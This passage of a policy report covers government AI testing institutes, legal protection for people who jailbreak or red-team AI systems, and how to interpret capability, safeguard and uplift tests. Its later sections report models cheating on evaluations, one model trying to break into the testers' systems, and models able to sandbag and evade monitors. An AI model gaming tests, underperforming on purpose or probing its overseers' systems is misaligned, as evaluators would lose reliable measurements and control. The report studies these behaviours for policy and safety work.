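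The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of open and closed models is one example of research with this kind of wide benefit. The institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An official considering whether to withhold a closed model because it is too good at hacking can use the current gap to estimate how soon anyone could download a similar model.

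Companies also have reasons to keep what they know to themselves, as Microsoft did after its Bing Chat failure. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about AI progress stays inside the companies. They recall that OpenAI published detailed information about the design and training of GPT-3 in 2020, when such openness was still normal. They recommend more disclosure, some of it voluntary and some required by law. That would cost taxpayers less than a new laboratory, but a company can disclose only the results of tests it has run, and it may never have tested whether its model could help someone break into a water company.

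Governments also need employees who understand the results. An official who receives a 200-page system card has to know which tests were too easy and which questions the developer avoided. University grants and disclosure laws don't put that expertise inside government. Transformer reports that UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Having such expertise within government is the best reason for an in-house institute, even when outside researchers could do some of the testing more cheaply.

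### Objections and replies

UK AISI's record is evidence that a public institute can do more than repeat developers' work badly, even though developers know their own models best and have far more computing power. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, according to Transformer. These credits are fairly good evidence because developers rarely have a reason to exaggerate the flaws that outsiders find in their products. UK AISI had the advantage of early access. A British minister told the House of Lords in June that it was among only a handful of organisations to have both Anthropic models before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

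The same system cards list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. The difference can't be firmly attributed to CAISI's smaller budget, because UK AISI also has more than three times the staff, and CAISI may have reported vulnerabilities without receiving public credit. A count of vulnerabilities also doesn't measure how serious they were.

It is harder to show that funded research has changed a government's decisions. According to Hansard, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in Parliament that UK AISI's work before release had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The research could have prevented the images only if the developer or a regulator had acted on it. Dodds then raised the idea of compulsory vetting, which would let officials stop a release. In the American case, CAISI tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline,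 but Transformer found that the tests seemed to have little influence on the decision. More funding alone would not have given the tests more influence.

Political interference is a more serious objection, and recent events support it. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists the adoption of American AI, at home and abroad, among CAISI's focus areas, which gives the centre a reason to test American AI less strictly. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House has also asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down their findings to please the industry, while others expect the closer connection to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

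British ministers steer their institute too. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary explained that the institute's new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud (Kyle, 2025). Governments are entitled to set priorities for research they pay for, and these are sensible. But the institute may now come under closer political control, because the government said in July 2026 that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. The move could help its findings reach decision-makers, but it could also make embarrassing findings easier to suppress.

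Putting CAISI into statute would make it harder to abolish, but would not by itself stop an official from withholding a report. A legal duty to publish, with exceptions for dangerous details, would address that directly. Funding outside researchers would also help, because they could repeat a test whose result the government had suppressed. Relying on developers' money instead would expose researchers to commercial pressure, which is no better than political pressure when they are judging whether the developer's own product is safe to sell.

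Some findings would also help attackers. Criminals can use a working universal jailbreak as soon as a researcher publishes it. An institute can reduce this danger by giving the details to the developer first and publishing only how often the attack worked. It can keep the most dangerous results secret for longer, but this makes them harder for outsiders to check. For university research, the funder can make coordinated disclosure a condition of the grant, though a grant does not give a researcher permission to attack a company's chatbot.

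## Legal protection for people who test AI systems

Someone who tests a commercial AI system without the company's permission usually breaches a contract and may also break anti-hacking or copyright law. In practice the contract causes the most trouble, because the company can enforce it quickly by closing the tester's account.

### Terms of service and account bans

Chatbots' terms of service forbid certain requests, usually even from researchers testing whether the model refuses. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI companies in March 2024 and found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited common research methods such as jailbreaking. The terms let companies close accounts without giving a reason, or even sue. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process.

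To the group's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended the accounts of people doing research in the public interest, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, so nobody else can check whether the companies had good grounds. It does describe one artist, whose account Midjourney suspended repeatedly and without warning after the artist showed that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Such bans can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and opening a new account is difficult when the company has also blocked the researcher's credit card and email address.

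A ban can also end a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account. In informal discussions with Longpre and colleagues, researchers described waiting to see what others got away with, choosing milder attacks, and sharing results only with people they knew. All of them had done some research, so the discussions left out anyone the risk had deterred entirely.

Fear of bans also weakens the evidence that reaches officials. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which lobbies for legal protection of security research, quoted researchers who ran only "a small experiment" because of request caps and the risk of suspension. Longpre and colleagues add that most research of this kind covered Meta's open-weight Llama models or OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. Officials may therefore have known the least about companies that strictly enforced their terms.

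### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. It applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue.

Logging in with a stolen password clearly breaks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A jailbreak is a harder case, because the researcher has permission to use the system and only types prompts into it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, not by misusing information he was entitled to obtain. That helps a researcher who has only breached a usage policy. But the Court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits, so a company could still argue that its terms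 of service did so.

Longpre and colleagues accept that the legal analysis is complicated but argue that the risk to researchers is real. Most of their evidence comes from older security research, where companies threatened and sued people who found flaws. Their closest AI example is OpenAI's claim, in response to a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times, that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. They cite no case of an AI company suing a researcher over a jailbreak.

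In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. It greatly reduces their risk of prison, but companies can still sue them, and the department could withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

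Legal protection for researchers had not improved by August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the advocacy project disclose.io. That month President Trump signed a memorandum letting vetted private firms hack foreign criminal groups. The memorandum did not amend the Act or mention good-faith research. The law firm Crowell & Moring, cited in the newsletter, thought that even these government-approved hackers could face civil suits if they touched an innocent party's computers.

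### When a flaw is not a "security" flaw

Whether the Justice Department's policy covers a researcher also depends on what she is looking for. If she finds that a hidden line in an email can make an AI assistant forward someone's inbox, she has found a security flaw. If she finds that a chatbot ranks job applicants lower because they have foreign names, she may struggle to call her work security research, because nobody has broken into anything. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists discrimination, toxic language, inaccuracy and synthetic intimate images among the problems that existing protections may not cover.

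A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon falls between these cases. The researcher has bypassed a safeguard, as an intruder might, but the danger comes from the model's answer, and the company's computers are unharmed. She can point to the word "safety" in the department's definition, but a prosecutor might disagree with her reading because the definition also requires a security flaw or vulnerability.

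During the 2024 proceedings described below, the Justice Department wrote to the Copyright Office in support of wider protection for AI research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy later reported that the department was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws.

### Section 1201 and the Copyright Office

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from getting around technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The government has exempted breaking the encryption on a tractor's software to repair the tractor. Without that exemption, a mechanic who did so could violate the section even without copying anything. Companies can sue, and a wilful violation for commercial gain can be a crime.

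Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions. Petitioners must show that the ban is hindering lawful uses of a type of work, or probably will within three years. Security researchers already have an exemption, and in 2023 a petitioner asked for one covering research into bias in generative AI. The request grew to cover "trustworthiness" research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council supported it. IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI* reports that opponents called it too broad and said it rested on a "sparse, undeveloped record".

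The Office refused the exemption in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms and not from section 1201. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes the final rule's conclusion that an exemption therefore "would not ameliorate their concerns". She had a point, since an exemption from copyright law cannot make a company reopen an account.

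Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had backed an exemption. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, explained that the NTIA tends to consider what would be good policy, while the Copyright Office asks what section 1201 gives it authority to do.

The refusal still helped researchers, because the Office also said that several common techniques do not violate section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which sided with the petitioners, lists them as using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around rate limits. If a company threatens a researcher under section 1201 for using one of these techniques, the researcher can now cite the Office's view, though a court could disagree with it. The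 Office's view also doesn't cover every technique. Someone who breaks the encryption on a phone app to extract its AI model and test it for bias may still violate the section, because the existing exemption is for security research.

A new round began in June 2026, with petitions due by August 24. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which opponents contested. The exemption for security research is therefore likely to continue until October 2030. On October 28 the Office announced that it had sorted the contested renewal and the other requests into ten classes. In its summary, the Office names only a class on software repair, so it is unclear whether any of the others covers AI research.

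Supporters have until December 7 to submit evidence, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and supporters and neutral parties can reply until March 22. Anyone arguing for an AI exemption will have to address the reasons it was refused in 2024. The best evidence would be a case in which a technical lock stopped a researcher from doing lawful work, because examples of account bans were not enough in 2024.

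### Britain and Latvia

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer's programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, and has no specific defence for research. As in the United States, its application to jailbreaks probably depends on whether breaking the terms of service ends a user's permission to use the system. UK AISI avoids the problem when it tests a model with the developer's consent, but a British academic who runs the same test without consent cannot be sure it is legal.

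The government has drafted a defence in its National Security Bill. An analysis presented at the CyberUK conference found that the defence would cover only British nationals chartered by the UK Cyber Security Council, and only when they scan systems for weaknesses. That is about 300 of 69,600 professionals, according to a June issue of *Policy Pulse*. The newsletter campaigns for broader protection, but if it describes the draft correctly, the defence wouldn't protect even those 300 when they jailbreak a chatbot, because typing prompts isn't scanning.

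Latvia may go further. Its defence ministry consulted until August 28, 2026 on an amendment to the National Cyber Security Law that would create a safe harbor for researchers, *Policy Pulse* noted that month. Researchers can't rely on the amendment until it becomes law. If the safe harbor is written for conventional security flaws, it would be unclear, as it is under the American policy, whether it protects people who test AI systems for biased or dangerous answers.

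### What companies can promise

A company can remove much of the risk to researchers itself. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to offer two protections, a legal safe harbor and a technical one. They built on earlier proposals, including the Hacking Policy Council's 2023 call for governments to extend legal protection to independent AI red teaming. Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue over good-faith testing. It agrees to treat the testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any conflicting terms of service for the research. Under the technical safe harbor, the company also promises not to ban the researcher's account for the same work, since a ban could end the project even if the company never sued.

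Both promises would cover any output the usage policy forbids. The safe harbors that Anthropic and Meta offered in early 2024 covered only conventional security problems, such as unauthorised access to an account. The companies also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, so a researcher who disagreed had little protection.

OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. They judged that, of the seven companies' policies, OpenAI's came closest to full legal protection, but they found its scope unclear. They had asked OpenAI how its usage policy treated research and received no reply. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers reported harmful answers immediately and used them only to document the result. Anthropic has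 since invited outsiders to attack its safeguards through a jailbreak bounty, which protects only testers who follow its terms.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for organisations that invite outsiders to look for flaws, introduced a more general protection called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, not to take legal action, and to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also promises to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over the authorised work, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*.

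HackerOne's version fixes the "sole discretion" problem. If the two sides disagree about good faith, they should try to settle it themselves and, failing that, look to established practice in security research. The organisation also can't retroactively withdraw protection from research that qualified.

The main limit of HackerOne's AI safe harbor is that it binds only organisations that adopt it. New HackerOne programmes include the older safe harbor for conventional security research by default, but organisations must choose to add the AI version. Adopting it doesn't expand the list of systems that researchers may test, and it covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. If an airline adopts it for a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model, the airline promises not to sue a researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot, but the model's developer makes no such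 promise. HackerOne's examples of organisations with safe harbors include General Motors and the US Postal Service, but no developer of frontier models.

Companies cannot exempt testers from criminal law. Longpre and colleagues point out that in some places it can be illegal to knowingly generate certain material, especially images and video, even to show that a model will produce it. They want governments to issue clear guidance for such tests and, where appropriate, create statutory safe harbors.

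### A test without permission

Suppose a chemist at an American university pays for a public chatbot and, without asking the company, tests whether jailbreaks will get it to explain how to make a nerve agent. She never tries to make one, tells the company what she found, and keeps the prompts to herself while it works on a fix.

| Source of risk | If the company has promised nothing | If it has promised a safe harbor |
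|---|---|---|
| Account ban | No protection | A technical safe harbor protects her |
| Lawsuit for breach of contract | No protection | A legal safe harbor protects her |
| Lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Uncertain, though *Van Buren* helps her | A legal safe harbor protects her |
| Federal charges under the same Act | Justice Department policy probably protects her | The company's consent strengthens her case |
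| Claim under section 1201 | The Copyright Office's view protects her in practice | A legal safe harbor removes the remaining doubt |
| Laws against the material itself | Depends on what she asks for and where she lives | No change |

An outside researcher who finds a flaw in an AI system is best protected against federal charges and copyright claims, and least protected against an account ban, the measure companies are known to have used. Reporting the flaw privately, as coordinated disclosure requires, is good evidence of good faith but doesn't oblige the company to keep her account open. Whistleblower laws are unlikely to help her because they mainly protect employees.

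A researcher testing a company's chatbot is in a worse legal position if the company bans her and she opens another account. The Copyright Office does not think this violates section 1201, but the company could argue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that the ban had ended her authorisation. If she were testing for racial bias, she would also have a weaker claim to the Justice Department's protection. If she tested an open-weight model instead, she would have no account to lose, but she would learn little about the company's chatbot.

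### Whether attackers could hide behind good faith

A criminal caught jailbreaking a company's model could claim that he was only testing it, so Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor should depend on a person's conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, rather than on his stated intentions. They would require a researcher to test only permitted systems, report flaws promptly and, usually, keep the details confidential for 90 days. He must not disrupt the service, and if he finds other people's data, he must stop, report it and delete his copies.

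Under these conditions, a legal safe harbor gives attackers very little. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write fake bank emails and sends them to pensioners loses the safe harbor because he has reported nothing and harmed people, and fraud remains a crime in any case. A cleverer attacker might find two jailbreaks, report one and keep the other for himself. If nobody discovered the second, he would escape a lawsuit over the first. But without a safe harbor he could have kept quiet about both and probably still escaped, and the company would have had no report to act on.

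A technical safe harbor carries more risk, because a ban can stop an attacker before he does harm. A company that sees only the prompts can't easily tell a chemist testing its model from someone who wants to make a nerve agent. Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers register beforehand, giving their names, institution, topics and timetable. When the company's systems flag an account, staff check it against the register and can suspend an unregistered user at once. For a registered one, they check whether the institution is genuine, whether the prompts fit the stated project and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. If they still have doubts, they can suspend the account and call the researcher's supervisor. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and should get an answer within a set time, such as 30 days.

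An attacker could still lie on the form or steal a registered researcher's account. The damage would be limited if the company kept its filters on, which the proposal appears to allow, since it asks companies only not to penalise accounts. The attacker would have more chances to find a jailbreak, but would not get a model without safeguards. Longpre and colleagues admit that nobody has measured this trade-off. It matters more now than in 2024 because a jailbroken current model can give an attacker much more capable help with hacking.

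Companies already vet people for access to dangerous capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for offensive security work, only to users who had passed its strictest checks. The model completes 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard model with safeguards, according to *Policy Pulse*. A company that can vet people for a hacking tool can probably vet them for permission to test a chatbot, although these checks authorise people only to use a model, not to attack its safeguards.

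Vetting also tends to favour people whose employer can vouch for them. A university chemist would pass easily, but the artist whom Midjourney suspended might have had no institution to name. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits approve researchers in place of the companies, with the National AI Research Resource, the public computing programme, helping to choose them. This would make it harder for a company to turn away its critics. People outside any institution would depend more on the proposed appeals process, but they would have to do the research first and argue afterwards to have their accounts restored.

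## What security tests measure and what their results can support

An official can use a test result only if she knows what the researcher measured. People easily confuse capability tests, safeguard tests and uplift trials, as when someone cites a jailbreak as proof that a chatbot could help a beginner build a weapon.

| Test | What goes in | What testers score | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
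| Capability test | A model, a task, tools and a computing budget | How often or how far the model gets | A success shows that the model can do the task in that setting. A failure shows only that it didn't on that budget |
| Safeguard test | A protected model, forbidden requests, and an attacker with a given skill and amount of time | Effort spent before the model reliably complies | An estimate of what a similar attacker would need |
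| Uplift trial | Two similar groups of people, one with the model and one without | The difference in their success | An estimate for that model, that task and people like those in the trial |

### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to find out whether models can carry out a long cyberattack on their own. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The model starts with access to the network and a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Testers count the steps it completes before the budget runs out.

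UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None of them completed a scenario, and the best single run reached 22 steps. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10.

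The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network. An official could cite the result when urging dentists and small shops to update their software, but not as evidence that the model would succeed against a large bank.

### What ten attempts can establish

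One genuine success shows that a model can complete the whole attack, but ten attempts are far too few to estimate its success rate precisely. If the model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the exact binomial 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If it succeeds in 6 of 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%. If testers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

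The two intervals overlap a great deal, and a direct comparison is also inconclusive. Together, the older and newer checkpoints succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If both were equally likely to succeed, those successes would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they claim a difference.

The newer checkpoint may well be better, since it also finished a second simulated network, an industrial one called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the older version had never finished it. But the runs on the 32-step network don't establish an improvement by themselves. Testers would need 40 to 50 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. The same problem affects rankings of different models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step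 network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is also statistically compatible with its having the same success rate as the newer checkpoint. The AI Security Institute acknowledged in its work on computing budgets that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

Whether this imprecision matters depends on the rule. An attacker can usually try again, and if each attempt has an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about even. At 30% per attempt, it is 97%. A rule that covers any model able to complete such an attack can therefore be applied without an exact rate. The imprecision does matter if a rule covers only models that succeed more than half the time, because both checkpoints' intervals include 50% and neither result would settle whether the rule applied. Ten failures in ten attempts wouldn't show that a model is unable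 to complete the attack, because they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%.

### How much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard

Testers pose as attackers and record how long they need to get a protected model to answer forbidden requests reliably. UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert defeated one system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Defeating the other's took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak.

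UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. If it had scored systems only as pass or fail, they would all have failed, and officials would have missed a roughly 40-fold difference in the effort needed to break two of them. The effort also varies within a single system. Developers have put stronger safeguards on biology than on most subjects, and UK AISI often found it much easier to get systems to answer other harmful requests. An official who hears that a model resisted attack for seven hours should find out which requests the testers tried.

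A security test's result is useful only if the testers were at least as well equipped as real attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes giving testers everything a novice attacker could get, including a cash budget, other AI models and any jailbreak posted online. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving them extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a determined criminal might work on the problem for much longer than a paid tester. If a team with those advantages fails to get past the safeguards, the developer has some reason for confidence, but it learns very little if the team had only an ordinary customer account and one afternoon.

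Hours of effort alone are not enough to estimate risk. Seven hours might deter a bored teenager but not a terrorist group, and a model that complies may still give answers that are wrong or that a novice can't follow. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a way to estimate how much misuse the safeguards would prevent by combining the measured effort with capability tests and assumptions about likely attackers. A regulator could then set a limit on the estimated risk. The approach is sensible, but it depends on knowing how many people would give up after a given number of hours, which no test of the model can measure. The Google DeepMind paper also says that researchers still need to work out how the difficulty of an attack relates to overall risk.

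### Whether a model helps people in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers, while the other could use only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked in a real laboratory, without instructions, on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

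The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. The trial found no benefit from the models on this measure, but it could easily have missed one because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

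After seeing how few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, which also included basic pipetting and measuring RNA. They estimated that models made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore have been anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling, although a benefit is more likely than not. This estimate deserves less weight than a planned one, because choosing an analysis after seeing results gives researchers more freedom to find an effect. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Such partial progress matters for security because a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks, as participants did. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) likewise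 recommends measuring success at several stages instead of recording a single yes or no.

Tests of written protocols have found larger effects than the laboratory trial. UK AISI reported that non-experts who used models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have, or 2.7 times as many.) Both findings can be right, because following a protocol takes manual skill that text conveys badly. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Results may conflict, however, on whether novices who use models more do better. In UK AISI's internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, while Hong and colleagues found that heavier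 users did no better at growing cells, the only task for which they checked this.

The trial can't determine what rules current models need, because it ended in August 2025 and developers have released much more capable models since. Some obstacles were specific to models of the time, which often gave participants wrong DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make fewer such errors, and that people are getting better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Regulators can still learn from the trial that a high score on a biology quiz is poor evidence that a model will help a beginner in a laboratory. They would need a new trial to conclude that a model released this autumn won't help a beginner.

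### Marginal risk as a procedure

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. The core of the method is a comparison:

1. Fix the threat. "Cyberattacks" is too vague to measure, but "an unskilled criminal steals patient records from a dentist's network" is specific enough.
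2. Measure what existing tools allow. Suppose that 10 of 100 unskilled testers can break into a replica of the network with the tools already available.
3. Measure the new model under the same conditions. Suppose that 14 of 100 similar people succeed with its help.
4. Compare. The marginal risk is 4 percentage points.

*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) summarises the full framework, which also covers existing defences, how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, and the assumptions behind the answer. Researchers who can't run an experiment sometimes use estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without AI from past incidents and expert advice, then estimates how much a model would change it.

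*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that red-team reports rarely measure what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as web search. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most current evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with this baseline.

Even a careful comparison has a serious weakness if the baseline moves. Suppose a regulator allows any model that adds no more than 5 points to the burglar's success rate. The first model raises it from 10% to 14% and passes. The next developer compares its model with the first one. This model raises the rate to 18% and also passes. After five such releases the rate is 30%, three times the original, and every model has passed. If the regulator had kept the original 10% as the baseline, the second model would have failed.

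*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company can deliberately get an unacceptable increase in risk approved by splitting it into smaller steps, and that the total grows faster when many companies each take their own steps. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that small increases can accumulate unnoticed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify whether developers compared a new model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous model already available.

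A fixed baseline isn't enough either. If anyone can already download a model that gets the burglar to 26%, blocking one that gets him to 30% will prevent few burglaries. The regulator needs both comparisons, because the fixed baseline shows how far the danger has risen and the moving one shows how much she could prevent by refusing this model. She should also be careful about what she counts as already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a company can quickly withdraw a closed model but not published weights, so a closed model on sale today does little to justify publishing the weights of an equally dangerous one.

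### How a careful test can still mislead

Testers can miss a capability by stopping too soon. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the 32-step attack until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens, so a test with a smaller budget would have made every model look incapable of it. UK AISI also estimated the length of the longest cyber tasks that the leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. When it raised the budget for each task from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, its estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score shows only the minimum the model can do. Extra computing doesn't always help, though. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

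The scoring rules can matter even more. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
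|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable for measuring honest software work. An official worried about hacking might count it as a success, since much of hacking is finding an unguarded way to the answer. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

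UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model checked tried to cheat in some cyber tests. When a setup mistake by staff made one task impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. Neither asking models afterwards whether they had cheated nor reading their written reasoning reliably revealed cheating. UK AISI has people review the transcripts before it publishes a score, but a tester with a week before release may not have time to do this.

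A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. It might deliberately perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. By December 2025, UK AISI had found that models could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors, but it had found no evidence of a model doing so unprompted. That evidence is now a year old. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, which doesn't prove that the model held anything back. Such reasoning still makes a low score harder to trust than a high one, because a model can deliberately fail a task but can't fake a working attack on a network that testers have checked for shortcuts.

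Finally, test results go out of date quickly. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on were well ahead of that trend. Those two models also scored almost perfectly on its longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure how much better they were. UK AISI published results for two versions of Mythos Preview about a month apart, so a finding can go out of date even without a new product launch.

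### What a regulator should ask of a finding

How strong a finding must be depends on its use. One verified success on a simulated network is enough to justify telling companies to fix their security, but a regulator who wants to ban a model for being worse than its rivals needs a measured difference between them.

- What did the testers compare, and for whom? *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the alternative in one sentence. For the biology trial, that would be the effect of mid-2025 models on completing three laboratory tasks, for novices in the Boston area, compared with the internet alone. Anyone who reads that sentence can see that the trial didn't cover trained biologists.
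- How many attempts or people does the result rest on, and what range of true values fits it? "Three in ten" and "300 in 1,000" are the same percentage, but the second would put the true rate between about 27% and 33%.
- How hard did the testers try? She should know their budget, their access, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.
- Who read the transcripts, and would the conclusion change if the testers scored cheating differently?
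- Which version did they test, and what would make them test again? UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were adequate at release. A regulator could attach an expiry date to the finding itself.
- Who could have stopped them from publishing? METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

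## Government testing before a model is released

Like METR, the US government's testing centre sees unreleased models only because developers agree to show them. No federal law requires developers to submit a model for testing, wait for the results or act on them. Even so, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol by almost two weeks in the summer of 2026 at the White House's request.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

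The centre signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. The companies agreed to give it early access to models and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The centre planned to suggest safety improvements in return, working closely with its British counterpart.

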